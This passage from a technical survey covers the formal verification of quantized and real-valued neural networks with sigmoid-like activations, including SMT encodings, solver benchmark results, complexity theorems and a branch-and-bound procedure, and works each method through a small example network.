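If the softmax is only the last step of a classifier, the verifier can leave it out and compare the scores that enter it, because the exact softmax preserves their order. An integer softmax can round two different scores to the same output, so leaving it out is valid only if the device also picks the class from the scores before the softmax. Language models use the softmax inside the network, where the verifier cannot leave it out.

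Whatever it costs, the bit-vector encoding is exact, so the method remains complete.

### Floating-point code

For devices that compute the activation in floating point, SMT-LIB has a floating-point theory that models the rounding of each basic operation, and solvers can translate it into bits as well. The theory has no exponential function. IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic, only recommends one, and the C99 standard leaves the accuracy of library functions to the implementer. An exact encoding therefore has to include the source code of the device's own math library.

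*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tests eight existing verifiers for C programs on code of this kind. Its benchmark contains 912 small programs, each with a property known in advance to hold or fail. Of these properties, 57 concern single activation functions: ELU, Gaussian, GELU, GLU, logistic (the sigmoid), ReLU, SoftPlus, SoftSign, step and tanh. A typical property is that the function never decreases, is symmetric, or stays below a given line. Manino and colleagues ran the functions on all possible 32-bit inputs and found that 44 of the 57 properties hold and 13 fail.

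SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), always increases in exact arithmetic but not in 32-bit arithmetic. For example, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, while the slightly larger input 15.000003 gives 0.93749994. Interval bounds that evaluate only the two ends of an interval would therefore be wrong for the 32-bit version.

Each verifier had 900 seconds of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory per program. The results for the 57 activation properties were:

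| Verifier | Correct | Wrong | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESBMC | 27 | 0 | 30 |
| CBMC | 23 | 33 | 1 |
| Pinaka | 19 | 36 | 2 |
| 2LS | 12 | 0 | 45 |
| PeSCo | 11 | 0 | 46 |
| CPAChecker | 10 | 0 | 47 |
| UAutomizer | 8 | 4 | 45 |
| DIVINE | 4 | 0 | 53 |

The best tool decided fewer than half of the properties, although each one concerns a single function, not a network. CBMC and Pinaka gave a verdict on almost every property, but most of their verdicts were wrong. About three quarters of these programs call the mathematical library. CBMC treats most library functions as returning an arbitrary number, sometimes within a plausible range, so it reports violations that the real functions cannot produce. All wrong verdicts from CBMC, Pinaka and UAutomizer were false alarms of this type. In a robustness query, these would appear as false attacks, which a user can detect by running the network.

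Manino and colleagues then added the source code of two libraries, MUSL and CORE-MATH. Over all 912 programs, the MUSL code reduced CBMC's wrong verdicts from 121 to 25 and Pinaka's from 82 to 5. But CBMC's correct verdicts fell from 371 to 354, and Pinaka's rose only from 115 to 123. ESBMC, which already contains parts of MUSL, dropped from 162 correct verdicts to 147 and gave three wrong ones. With CORE-MATH, ESBMC's correct verdicts fell to 131. Supplying the code removes many false alarms, but it also gives the solver more arithmetic to process.

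Whole networks with curved activations were harder still. The benchmark has one such category, 80 programs with Hopfield networks, which repair corrupted patterns of plus and minus signs. The networks have 4 to 64 neurons, use tanh or SoftSign, and run for one to four steps. ESBMC decided none of the programs, and CBMC got 36 right and 24 wrong.

The version of a tool also matters. The 2021 version of ESBMC gave 115 wrong verdicts on the same benchmark, 34 of them false proofs. By 2022 the total had risen to 315, largely because one proof technique was implemented incorrectly, a fault the developers found only after releasing an earlier version of the benchmark. The 2024 version made no errors, the 2025 version made ten, and the 2026 version again made none but decided only 114 programs correctly. Sena and colleagues used ESBMC for their table experiments in 2021. Their programs used fixed-point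 arithmetic, so the floating-point errors may not affect them, but rerunning those queries with a current version would be worthwhile.

Running the activation's code on all 256 inputs is still the better method for an 8-bit activation with a fixed scale. A verifier needs the floating-point theory mainly for dynamic quantization, where the scale is also unknown.

### Real numbers and intervals

Over the real numbers, the sigmoid takes one line, as in the encoding that Guidotti, Pandolfo and Pulina (2023) used in *Leveraging Satisfiability Modulo Theory Solvers for Verification of Neural Networks*:

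```
(define-fun sigmoid ((x Real)) Real
  (/ 1 (+ (exp (- x)) 1)))
```

Such formulas are hard to solve, and no known method is guaranteed to decide all of them. One common approach is interval constraint propagation, which gives every variable an interval and repeatedly removes values that cannot be part of a solution. Suppose y = sigmoid(x), with x between 0 and 1 and y between 0.6 and 0.9. Since sigmoid(1) is about 0.731 and sigmoid(0.405) is about 0.6, the solver can lower the upper bound of y to 0.731 and raise the lower bound of x to 0.405. It rounds all bounds outward so that rounding never removes a solution.

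When the intervals stop shrinking, the solver splits one of them and examines each half. If an interval becomes empty, that half contains no solution, and if the solver rules out every part, the formula is unsatisfiable. *Delta-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (2012) calls this "branch-and-prune". Proving that a solution exists is harder, because a very small box may contain a solution or merely come close to one. The solver iSAT often returns such a box as a candidate solution, which the user must check.

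The solver dReal makes this uncertainty precise by relaxing every constraint by a small number δ. A condition τ = 0 becomes −δ ≤ τ ≤ δ, and τ < 0 becomes τ < δ. If the relaxed formula has a solution, the original is called δ-satisfiable. For example, no number satisfies both x = 0 and sigmoid(x) = 0.5004, because sigmoid(0) is 0.5, but the two conditions are δ-satisfiable with δ = 0.001. An answer of "unsatisfiable" still proves that the original formula has no solution.

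*Descriptive Control Theory* (2014) calls algorithms of this kind δ-complete, meaning they always end with a correct answer about satisfiability up to δ. Complete robustness verification needs a stronger guarantee, because a query can be δ-satisfiable even when no attack exists. *MCSAT Modulo Transcendental Arithmetics* (Gallego-Hernández, Lipparini and Mansutti, 2026) tested several solvers on 2,512 formulas with exponentials and trigonometric functions. With δ = 0.001, dReal answered "δ-satisfiable" for 558 of them, and the paper's new solver proved that 226 of those had no solution. Reducing δ to a billionth changed dReal's results very little. The formulas came from mathematics and models of physical systems, so the proportion could be different for neural networks.

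### Replacing the curve with straight lines

MathSAT and cvc5 use incremental linearization, which starts with almost no information about the exponential and adds straight-line bounds as needed. *Satisfiability Modulo Transcendental Functions via Incremental Linearization* (Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues, 2018) replaces every exp(t) with a function constrained only to be positive, to equal 1 at t = 0, and to lie above the line t + 1 everywhere else. If this simpler formula has no solution, neither does the original. Otherwise, the solver finds a solution and checks it against the real exponential.

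For example, suppose the query is whether sigmoid(x) can reach 0.9 when x lies between 0 and 2. It cannot, because sigmoid(2) is 0.881. Writing t for −x and E for exp(t), the condition sigmoid(x) ≥ 0.9 means E ≤ 1/9, or about 0.111. One refinement step settles the query:

1. The solver proposes t = −2 and E = 0.1. These values satisfy all the facts it has about the exponential so far.
2. It computes bounds on exp(−2) from a Taylor series and finds that the true value is about 0.135, so the proposed point lies below the curve.
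3. The exponential curves upward, so every tangent stays below it. The solver adds the tangent near t = −2, slightly rounded down, as a new constraint: E ≥ 0.135 + 0.135 · (t + 2).
4. Since t is at least −2, E must now be at least 0.135. This contradicts E ≤ 0.111, and the formula is unsatisfiable.

If the proposed point lies above the curve, the solver adds secants, lines that connect two points on the curve. For example, E is at most 0.368 + 0.632 · (t + 1) for t between −1 and 0. In a whole network, the output of one sigmoid is used in the next weighted sum, so the solver also has to approximate the product in sigmoid(x) · (1 + E) = 1.

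Proving that an attack exists requires another technique. The exponential of any rational number other than 0 is irrational, so the solver cannot write down its exact value. Instead, it computes rational lower and upper bounds for each exponential and tries to show that the formula holds for every value between them. On 887 formulas from models of physical systems, this raised the number that MathSAT proved satisfiable from 44 to 72. If the scores of two classes are almost equal, the bounds must be very tight for the check to succeed.

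The solver of Gallego-Hernández and colleagues extends Yices2 and uses curves (polynomials and ratios of polynomials) as bounds instead of straight lines. With δ = 0.001 and a limit of 1,000 seconds, it proved 101 of the 2,512 formulas satisfiable and 954 unsatisfiable, reported 230 as δ-satisfiable, and gave no answer for about half. It solved far more unsatisfiable formulas than MathSAT within ten seconds, but its lead had shrunk to 44 formulas by the time limit, so straight lines may work better on the harder ones.

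### Tests on sigmoid networks

*Verification of Sigmoidal Artificial Neural Networks using iSAT* (Grundt, Jurj and colleagues, 2022) compared three encodings of the sigmoid. The first used operations iSAT already had to write the sigmoid as 1 = z · (1 + exp(−x)), where x is the input and z the output. The second added a propagation rule for the sigmoid, which works like the interval example above. The third enclosed the curve in boxes 0.5 wide between −8 and 8, with one more box at each end.

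They trained 16 networks to decide when a train should brake. Each had three inputs, two outputs and between 24 and 500 hidden neurons in two to five layers. With four properties per network and a limit of four hours per run, the results were:

| Encoding | Runs finished, of 64 | Average time, counting timeouts as 4 h |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid rule | 36 | 1.83 h |
| Existing operations | 32 | 2.15 h |
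| Boxes | 26 | 2.67 h |

The boxes were slowest overall, though much faster in some runs. Grundt and colleagues suspect that the many cases make the search harder, which could also affect lookup tables. The test does not show whether it would, because iSAT works with intervals rather than bits, and boxes allow a range of outputs where a device's table gives exactly one.

A harder property requires the network to always advise braking when the trains are too close together. iSAT proved 6 of the 16 networks safe with the sigmoid rule and 2 with the existing operations. These runs used a version of iSAT that balances its sums. Balancing sped up the solver, as it did in the bit-vector experiments, and the reason is unclear in both cases.

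Grundt and colleagues also tried two digit classifiers with 588 and 1,176 hidden neurons. They took 20 images, let each pixel change by up to 2.55 grey levels, and ran one query for each of the nine wrong digits, for a total of 360 queries across both networks. The sigmoid rule proved 119 and timed out on 241, while the encoding that uses existing operations proved 118. These networks are much larger than the quantized ones in the SMT experiments. However, an image is proved robust only if all nine of its queries are proved, and neither encoding found an attack. The nearly identical results suggest that interval propagation settled the easy queries without much searching.

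Guidotti and colleagues compared ReLU and curved activations more directly. They trained small networks to predict two temperatures and the torque of an electric motor from nine measurements. The networks had one hidden layer of 16, 32 or 64 neurons, or two layers of 16 and 8 or of 32 and 16. They checked whether changing each input by at most ε could change an output by a given tolerance or more, with the tolerance set to either 0.1 or 1. This gave 30 queries for each activation function, each limited to one hour.

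| Solver | ReLU | Sigmoid | Tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathSAT | 29 | 7 | 0 |
| cvc5 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| Z3 | 26 | not supported | not supported |
| Yices2 | 26 | not supported | not supported |

All seven sigmoid answers were proofs with the tolerance of 1. The data for the sigmoid networks ranged from 0 to 1, so this tolerance lets an output change by the full range of the training data. MathSAT did not solve a single sigmoid query with the stricter tolerance. Its times for the looser one, in seconds, were:

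| Hidden neurons | ε | ReLU | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.001 | 0.035 | 2.4 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 0.027 | 1.9 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 4.6 | 6.1 |
| 32 | 0.001 | 0.045 | 1,475 |
| 32 | 0.01 | 0.5 | timeout |
| 32 | 0.1 | 183 | timeout |
| 16 and 8 | 0.001 | 0.055 | 209 |
| 16 and 8 | 0.01 | 0.058 | 54 |
| 16 and 8 | 0.1 | 5.1 | 796 |

With 32 neurons and the smallest radius, the sigmoid query took about 33,000 times as long as the ReLU query. The sizes of the gaps are only a rough guide, because Guidotti and colleagues trained a separate network for each activation function. But the overall pattern is clear and supports the judgement of Lechner and colleagues about richer theories, at least for solvers not adapted to neural networks.

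The failure on tanh may be partly due to the encoding, which uses both exp(x) and exp(−x). Since tanh(x) equals 2 · sigmoid(2x) − 1, a single exponential would be enough. Guidotti and colleagues did not test this version.

### Rounding in a real-valued formula

None of these sigmoid networks rounds its sums or outputs to integers. A quantized network does both in every layer, and the real-valued formula has to include these steps. The activation in the example network is

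y = ⌊15 · sigmoid(u/2) + ½⌋

As in the verifier EQV, an integer variable y and two inequalities can express the rounding:

y ≤ 15 · sigmoid(u/2) + ½ < y + 1

For u = 3, the expression in the middle is 12.76, so y must be 12. Requantizing the weighted sum requires another integer variable. If the sum is 115 and the shift is 3, the rounded value r must satisfy 8r ≤ 115 < 8r + 8. A solver for mixed integer and real formulas typically ignores the integer requirement at first, so it might return r = 14.375. It then splits the problem into the cases r ≤ 14 and r ≥ 15 and finds that only r = 14 works.

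A network with 96 hidden neurons has 192 such variables, and clipping adds further cases. The sigmoid is easier to write in the real-valued theory, but every rounding step can force the solver to split the problem into cases, whereas a bit-vector solver handles rounding with almost no work.

Rounding also conflicts with the assumptions behind interval methods. Gallego-Hernández and colleagues require that shrinking a function's input interval enough makes its output interval as small as desired. The exponential has this property, but rounding down does not, because any interval with 8 in its interior, however narrow, contains numbers that round down to 7 and others that round down to 8. Their solver therefore could not simply add rounding to its supported functions and would also need integer variables.

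Relaxing the formula by δ makes it accept a wrong value for S(0). Since sigmoid(0) is exactly ½, 15 · sigmoid(0) is 7.5, which the example network rounds up, so S(0) is 8. The middle expression in the inequalities also equals 8, and y = 7 fails only because 8 < 8 is false. After relaxation, this condition becomes 8 < 8 + δ, which is true for every positive δ, so the relaxed formula accepts both 7 and 8.

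This is enough to produce a false attack on the example network, which is robust at (5, 3) with ε = 1. One of the allowed inputs is (4, 4), where u₁ and u₂ are both 0 and the true scores are A = 9 and B = 8. The relaxed formula allows S(u₁) = 7 and S(u₂) = 8, even though u₁ and u₂ are equal. Both scores are then 8, so A is no longer above B and the query is δ-satisfiable.

For the other 15 entries of S, the inequalities allow only the correct integer if δ is small enough, such as 0.001. The entries closest to a rounding boundary are u = −7 and u = 7, where 15 · sigmoid(u/2) is 0.44 and 14.56, each 0.06 away. Larger tables need a smaller δ. If the values of a 256-entry table fell at random between the boundaries, the closest would typically be about 0.002 of an output step away. For 65,536 entries with correspondingly fine outputs, the closest would typically be less than a hundred-thousandth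 of a step away.

If the scales are rational, an exact tie can occur only at zero, because the sigmoid is irrational at every other rational input. Whether a tie occurs there depends on the output scale and the rounding rule. With Google's output scale of 1/256, sigmoid(0) becomes exactly 128. That value is safe when rounding to the nearest integer but lies on a boundary when rounding down. Incremental linearization avoids the problem in both cases, because MathSAT treats exp(0) = 1 as exact.

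Even then, the proof covers the rounded mathematical sigmoid, not the device's routine. If a floating-point library returned 0.49999997 for sigmoid(0), the device would compute 7.9999996 before rounding down, and S(0) would be 7. Integer polynomials can differ from the true function by much more. For the proof to apply to the device, the verifier has to confirm that the formula and the device agree on every possible input. For an 8-bit activation with a fixed scale, running the device on every input already produces the complete lookup table.

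## Whether curved activations make the problem itself harder

There are three possible reasons why solvers take so much longer on sigmoid networks than on ReLU networks. Verification could be undecidable, meaning no program can answer every query, even with unlimited time and memory. It could be decidable but belong to a harder complexity class, so that worst-case time grows faster with network size. Or the two problems could be equally hard, and the difference could come from the formulas the solvers receive. Which reason applies depends on whether the network computes with real numbers or integers.

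### Real numbers and the exponential function

An algorithm can decide whether any statement about real numbers is true if the statement uses only addition, multiplication and comparisons. In the 1950s, the logician Alfred Tarski asked whether this still holds if statements may also contain the exponential function, and nobody has found the answer. No such algorithm exists if they may also contain the sine function.

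Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, proved that Tarski's question is equivalent to one about neural networks. Their networks may use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a less common function:

NLReLU(x) = ln(max(0, x) + 1)

A complete verifier for all such networks exists if and only if an algorithm for Tarski's problem exists.

One direction of the proof is a simple translation. Given an algorithm for Tarski's problem, a verifier can replace every y = sigmoid(x) with

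y · (exp(x) + 1) = exp(x)

and treat the other activations similarly. The algorithm then answers the query.

The other direction starts from a complete verifier and uses it to solve Tarski's problem. A network only multiplies unknowns by constants, so Isac and colleagues had to build the product of two unknowns from activation functions. For x between 0 and 1, they use the identity

ln x = sigmoid⁻¹(x) − 2 · tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x)

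For x = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0 − 1.099 + 0.405 = −0.693, which is ln 0.5. A query can express the inverse functions by introducing an unknown a and requiring sigmoid(a) = x. It can then use logarithms to express products, because for positive numbers c = a · b holds exactly when ln c = ln a + ln b. An earlier theorem by Macintyre and Wilkie completes the proof by reducing Tarski's problem to statements that begin with "there exist numbers such that", the same form as a verification query.

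This second direction needs NLReLU. For networks that use only the sigmoid, a positive answer to Tarski's question would provide a complete verifier, but a negative answer would not rule one out. Ivanov and co-authors had already proved that verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer. The general case remains open. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, November 2026) states that decidability for smooth activations such as tanh depends on contested hypotheses.

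Wurm (2024) notes in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* that if a network's activation resembles the exponential, it may be impossible to determine which output is largest, even for a single input. A program can compute two scores to more and more digits until it finds a difference, but if the scores are equal, it may never be able to stop. This problem doesn't arise with integer scores, which a program can compare in one step.

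### Complexity over the real numbers

NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete, and no known algorithm solves any of them in polynomial time. In verification, the proposed solution is an attack, so finding an attack is the problem in NP. Robustness, the absence of attacks, belongs to the complementary class co-NP.

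A second class, written ∃ℝ, contains the problems that reduce to asking whether a set of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. It includes NP and is probably larger. Wurm (2023), in *Complexity of Reachability Problems in Neural Networks*, classified the problem of finding an allowed input with a given kind of output. Together with a result on the identity function from the 2024 paper, this gives:

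| Activation in a real-valued network | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Identity | Polynomial time |
| ReLU and other piecewise-linear functions that are not linear | NP-complete |
| Polynomials that are not linear | ∃ℝ-complete |
| Exponential and various sigmoidal functions | ∃ℝ-hard |

"Hard" means at least as difficult as every problem in the class. The last row has no matching upper bound, which is consistent with decidability being an open question.

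Over the real numbers, curved activations seem to make exact verification harder. But the table applies to the smooth curve, while a device computes a step function. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, proves that checking a property of all allowed inputs is in co-NP for every network whose activations consist of finitely many straight pieces with rational coefficients. The pieces do not have to connect, and the paper explicitly includes step functions. Replacing the sigmoid with the quantized sigmoid S from the example network therefore brings the problem of checking robustness down to co-NP, even if the sums are still real numbers.

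### Verification with a tolerance

Much of the difficulty with smooth activations disappears if the verifier may be slightly wrong, within a tolerance δ on the network's output. Bournez and colleagues call this "robust verification", where "robust" refers to this tolerance and not to robustness against changed inputs.

For example, suppose a network outputs a score between 0 and 1 for the right class, and an attack is an allowed input that lowers the score to 0.5 or less. With δ = 0.01, the verifier must answer "yes" if some allowed input lowers the score to 0.51 or less, and "no" if every allowed input keeps the score above 0.52. If the lowest score is between 0.51 and 0.52, either answer is correct.

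Bournez and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete for tanh, sigmoid, GELU, SiLU and many other activations, even if no layer has more than six neurons. To show that it is in NP, they guess an input and compute the output with an error of at most δ/4. They answer "yes" if the result lies within 1.5δ of the forbidden region. In the example, the error is at most 0.0025 and the cut-off is 0.515. A true score of 0.51 or less is computed as at most 0.5125, and a true score above 0.52 as more than 0.5175, so the cut-off separates the two cases.

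The other half of the proof closely approximates a ReLU network with one that uses the smooth activation. A fast verifier for the smooth network would then also solve the ReLU problem, which is NP-hard.

With a tolerance, the verification problems for sigmoid and ReLU networks belong to the same complexity class. But as with the solver dReal, a "yes" may refer to an input that only comes close to being an attack. The theorem also requires a continuous activation, so it does not apply to staircase functions, and it does not cover softmax.

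### Integer networks with a fixed bit width

Because an integer network has finitely many inputs, verification is decidable for any activation function that the device can compute.

Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, proved that verification is NP-complete for a network whose weights are already stored in a given fixed-point or floating-point format. The result holds whether the allowed inputs and forbidden outputs are described by linear or bit-vector specifications. Linear specifications consist of linear inequalities, such as "score B is at least score A". Bit-vector specifications can also apply logical operations to the individual bits of the numbers.

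The proof that the problem is in NP has four steps. For the example network at the input (5, 3) with ε = 2, they are:

1. Guess an input, such as (5, 5).
2. Check that it is allowed. Both coordinates differ from the original by at most 2.
3. Run the network. The pre-activations are 0 and 2, and the scores are 9 for A and 11 for B.
4. Check the output. B wins, so the input is an attack.

A problem is in NP if a correct guess is short and can be checked quickly, whether or not there is a fast way to find it. Here the bit width keeps the guess short. For example, an image with 784 pixels of 8 bits each takes up 6,272 bits.

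These steps don't depend on the shape of the activation function. They only require the network to run in polynomial time, and looking up a table entry is at least as easy as computing a ReLU. The argument therefore appears to cover lookup tables, integer polynomials, softmax and any other routine fast enough for a device to use. This is an inference, because Alsmann and colleagues state their results for ReLU and say only that the results extend to piecewise-linear functions.

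Proving NP membership for real-valued ReLU networks takes a different argument, which relies on ReLU being piecewise linear. A real-valued attack might have coordinates that are too long to write down, so one cannot simply guess it. Guessing which neurons are active instead makes the network linear, and a linear program can then find the attack. Sigmoid networks don't reduce to a linear program this way, but if they are quantized, the attack consists of integers and can be guessed directly.

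Work on graph networks supports the inference. Chernobrovkin and colleagues studied quantized graph networks that may use any activation function. They proved that searching for a counterexample is NP-complete if the number of vertices is limited. Without this limit, the problem is complete for NEXPTIME, the class of problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. The problem becomes harder because the graph can be any size, not because of the activation function.

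A table could also make the problem easier. If every entry were the same, the network would ignore its inputs and verification would be trivial. The quantized sigmoid S does not make it easier, because its neurons can compute any logical formula. Let 0 stand for "false" and 15 for "true". The example network clips every pre-activation to the range from −8 to 7, and S(−8) and S(−7) are 0 while S(7) is 15. This gives

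not a = S(7 − a)

a and b = S(a + b − 22)

a or b = S(a + b − 8)

For example, if a is true and b is false, the second formula gives S(−7) = 0 and the third gives S(7) = 15. A first layer that computes S(15x − 113) turns a 4-bit input x into "false" if x is at most 7 and into "true" otherwise. Deciding whether some input makes the final neuron output 15 is then the same as deciding whether a logical formula can be true, which is the standard NP-complete problem. These gates work at a fixed bit width however long the formula is.

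At a fixed bit width, verification is therefore decidable and NP-complete with this sigmoid table, as it is with the ReLU.

### The PSPACE-hardness theorem

This seems to conflict with the theorem of Henzinger and colleagues that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes NP and is probably larger. Henzinger and colleagues concluded that quantized networks are harder to verify than real-valued ones, and that this partly explains why verifiers for quantized networks handle only small ones.

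They proved the theorem by translating quantified Boolean formulas into verification queries. An example of such a formula is

for every x₁ there is an x₂ such that x₁ ≠ x₂

where both variables are either 0 or 1. The formula is true, because x₂ can always be the opposite of x₁. Deciding such formulas is PSPACE-complete.

The translation uses very wide numbers to examine all cases at once. With k "for every" variables there are 2ᵏ cases, and each number in the network has one bit for each case. In the example, k is 1 and the numbers have two bits:

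1. The network produces the constant 01 for x₁, which lists its value in both cases.
2. An input neuron supplies the values of x₂ in the same two cases. The solver can choose 10.
3. The output specification compares the two numbers bit by bit and requires them to differ everywhere. Since 01 and 10 do, the query is satisfiable and the formula is true.

The order of the variables matters because if the formula began with "there is an x₂ such that for every x₁", x₂ could not depend on x₁. The network enforces this by copying the first bit of x₂ into the second position, which leaves only 00 and 11. Neither differs from 01 in both bits, so the formula is false.

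This construction depends on two assumptions that do not hold for an ordinary robustness query. The specification must be able to apply logical operations to whole bit-vectors, while robustness only requires comparing scores. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that their specification language is more expressive than most properties need. The bit width must also be part of the problem and written in binary, while in an 8-bit network it is fixed at 8. A formula with 20 "for every" variables needs numbers 1,048,576 bits wide, but that width takes only 21 binary digits to write. Such numbers are exponentially longer than the description of the problem, so an attack may be too long to guess.

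Alsmann and colleagues write that the theorem is widely misunderstood. It gives only a lower limit, PSPACE-hardness, and not PSPACE-completeness. They also attribute the increase from NP to PSPACE to the richer specification language, not to quantization. But their own results show that the language alone is not enough:

| Network | Linear specification | Bit-vector specification |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rational numbers | NP-complete | – |
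| Already quantized | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Fixed-point, width given separately in binary | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Floating-point, same, with a constant exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Floating-point, same, with any exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

The complexity class rises only if the query has a bit-vector specification and the bit width is given as a separate binary number. Alsmann and colleagues call networks whose width is given this way "dynamically quantised", but they don't mean software that chooses its scales at run time.

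The proof that the fixed-point problem is in PSPACE uses a machine that checks the network's arithmetic one bit at a time, starting with the lowest bit, as in adding long numbers by hand. The machine stores only its position, the carries, some rounding information, and a guess about which ReLU neurons are active. The size of a carry depends on the weights and the number of inputs but not on the width of the numbers, so the machine needs little memory even for very long numbers.

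This proof relies on the ReLU, whose output either copies the bits of the sum or is zero. Each output bit of a sigmoid can depend on every bit of the sum, so the machine would have to store the whole number. A curved activation might therefore raise the problem's complexity class for numbers with exponentially many bits, though no device uses such numbers.

### What complexity classes leave out

Two problems in the same complexity class can have very different running times, because the class describes how the worst case grows with the size of the network and ignores constant factors. At 8 bits, replacing two comparisons per neuron with 256 table rows adds only a constant factor, but that can still determine whether a solver finishes within an hour. The encoding can matter just as much when the problem stays the same. For example, integer programming far outperformed the SMT verifier on the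 same ReLU network.

The complexity classes also do not show how hard trained networks are to verify. Wurm cites a theorem by Soltanalian showing that randomness in the weights does not make the problem easy in general. If all the weights of a ReLU network receive small random changes, no sound and complete verifier can have a polynomial expected running time unless fast randomized algorithms exist for every problem in NP. But trained weights are not worst-case weights with added noise. Bournez and colleagues say that their worst-case analysis does not by itself explain how solvers behave on trained networks.

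They suggest measuring complexity by the number of unstable neurons, which are neurons whose bounds allow more than one piece of the activation. They say this number governs the running time of complete solvers in practice, but leave its effect on complexity as an open problem.

By this measure, the sigmoid could be much worse than the ReLU, because its neurons are unstable more often and each unstable neuron leaves more cases to check. Sigmoid queries could therefore be much slower in practice without belonging to a harder complexity class.

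The more expressive theories that Lechner and colleagues had in mind can make the problem harder. Encoding a quantized sigmoid with real numbers and an exponential turns a finite problem into one in a theory that may be undecidable, so any resulting slowness comes at least partly from the encoding.

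## Splitting the input range instead of solving one formula

A verifier can use branch and bound instead of giving a solver the whole robustness question as one formula. It computes quick bounds for the box of allowed inputs and, where they are too loose, cuts the box into smaller boxes and bounds each of those. Lechner and colleagues used this method in 2022 to build a complete verifier for quantized networks. They made their remark about more expressive SMT theories when comparing the verifier with SMT methods.

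### The procedure

The procedure keeps a stack of boxes that may still contain an attack. At the start the stack holds one box, which runs from a − ε to a + ε in every input. The procedure then repeats five steps:

1. Take a box off the stack.
2. Use interval bound propagation to compute a lower and an upper bound for every class score on this box.
3. If the lower bound for the right class exceeds the upper bounds for all other classes, the box contains no attack. Discard it and take the next box.
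4. Otherwise, search the box for an attack. If the search finds one, stop and report "vulnerable".
5. If the search finds nothing, choose the input with the widest range, cut that range in two, and put both resulting boxes on the stack.

If the stack becomes empty, the procedure reports "robust".

Step 4 searches with projected gradient descent, a standard attack that repeatedly moves the input in the direction that most favours a wrong class and pulls it back whenever it leaves the box. The search may miss an adversarial input, but this cannot produce a false proof, because when the search finds nothing, the procedure cuts the box and examines both parts.

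For step 2, Lechner and colleagues describe each range by its centre μ and half-width r. The range of a weighted sum has centre w₁μ₁ + … + wₙμₙ + b and half-width |w₁|r₁ + … + |wₙ|rₙ. The procedure requantizes both ends of this range and applies the activation function to them. Each layer therefore takes two matrix multiplications, which graphics processors (GPUs) do very quickly. The earlier verifiers for quantized networks rely on constraint solvers, which do not run on GPUs.

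A monotone activation function preserves order, so a curved one adds only two table lookups per neuron, one for each end of the range. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives the same rule for ReLU, sigmoid and tanh in real-valued networks.

Anyone who implements the method for a sigmoid has to change the published equations slightly. The layer definition allows any monotone activation, but the bound equations contain the clipped ReLU, so the sigmoid table must replace it there. The definition also limits the requantized sum only from above, while a table for signed inputs needs a lower limit too.

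### The example network, box by box

At the input (5, 3) with ε = 1, the first box contains nine inputs. The table lists the boxes in the order the procedure takes them off the stack. The last column is explained below.

| Box | x₁ | x₂ | Lowest A | Highest B | What happens | Sum of squares afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 6 | 2 to 4 | 9 | 11 | cut x₂ | 45 |
| 2 | 4 to 6 | 2 to 3 | 10 | 9 | discard | 9 |
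| 3 | 4 to 6 | 4 | 9 | 11 | cut x₁ | 5 |
| 4 | 4 to 5 | 4 | 9 | 9 | cut x₁ | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 8 | discard | 2 |
| 6 | 5 | 4 | 10 | 9 | discard | 1 |
| 7 | 6 | 4 | 12 | 11 | discard | 0 |

The first box is inconclusive because the bounds combine scores from different inputs. A is lowest at (4, 4), while B is highest at (6, 4). Cutting x₂ separates the six inputs with x₂ = 2 or 3, where A is at least 10 and B at most 9, from those with x₂ = 4. The inputs with x₂ = 4 have smaller margins, so the procedure has to cut their box until each input has its own. The ranges of x₁ and x₂ are equally wide at the start, and cutting x₁ first would also lead to seven boxes.

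Checking seven boxes instead of nine inputs saves no time, because computing the two bounds for a box takes about twice as much work as running the network once. The method is faster when the margin is larger. At (10, 2) with the same radius, A is at least 15 and B is at most 14, so one box is enough to verify all nine inputs.

Replacing the quantized sigmoid S with the hard sigmoid H from the section on deployed activation functions changes some of the scores, but the procedure visits the same seven boxes and reaches the same conclusions. In this example, the curved activation does not change the amount of work.

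### Why the procedure ends

Lechner and colleagues prove termination by counting the inputs in each box on the stack, squaring these counts and adding them up. In the example, the sum starts at 9² = 81. Discarding a box removes its square from the sum. Cutting a box with n inputs into parts with p and q inputs also lowers the sum, because n = p + q and therefore

n² = p² + q² + 2pq

The sum is a whole number that falls at every step and cannot go below zero, so the procedure must stop.

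The argument requires a finite number of inputs. A range of real numbers can be halved forever, and Lechner and colleagues note that verifiers based on interval bounds are generally incomplete for real-valued networks. In an integer network, repeated halving eventually reduces a box to a single input. The lower and upper bounds then both equal the network's actual scores for that input, whatever the activation function's shape.

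The published procedure has a small gap when scores tie. Suppose A were S(u₁) without the added 1. Both scores would then be 8 at (4, 4), so that point would be a counterexample to the property that A stays above B. If the attack search missed the point, splitting the input range would eventually isolate it.

However, Lechner and colleagues break ties in favor of the class with the smaller index. If A is the first class, the network still chooses A at (4, 4), (5, 4) and (6, 4), where the scores tie. The network is therefore robust under this rule, but step 3 requires the lower bound for A to be strictly greater than the upper bound for B. A box that contains only (4, 4) fails this test, contains no attack and cannot be split further, so the procedure as published could not finish. The proof of termination does not account for this case. The procedure could be fixed by running the network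 on each box that contains a single input and comparing the classes directly, or by accepting equal bounds in step 3 when the correct class has the smaller index.

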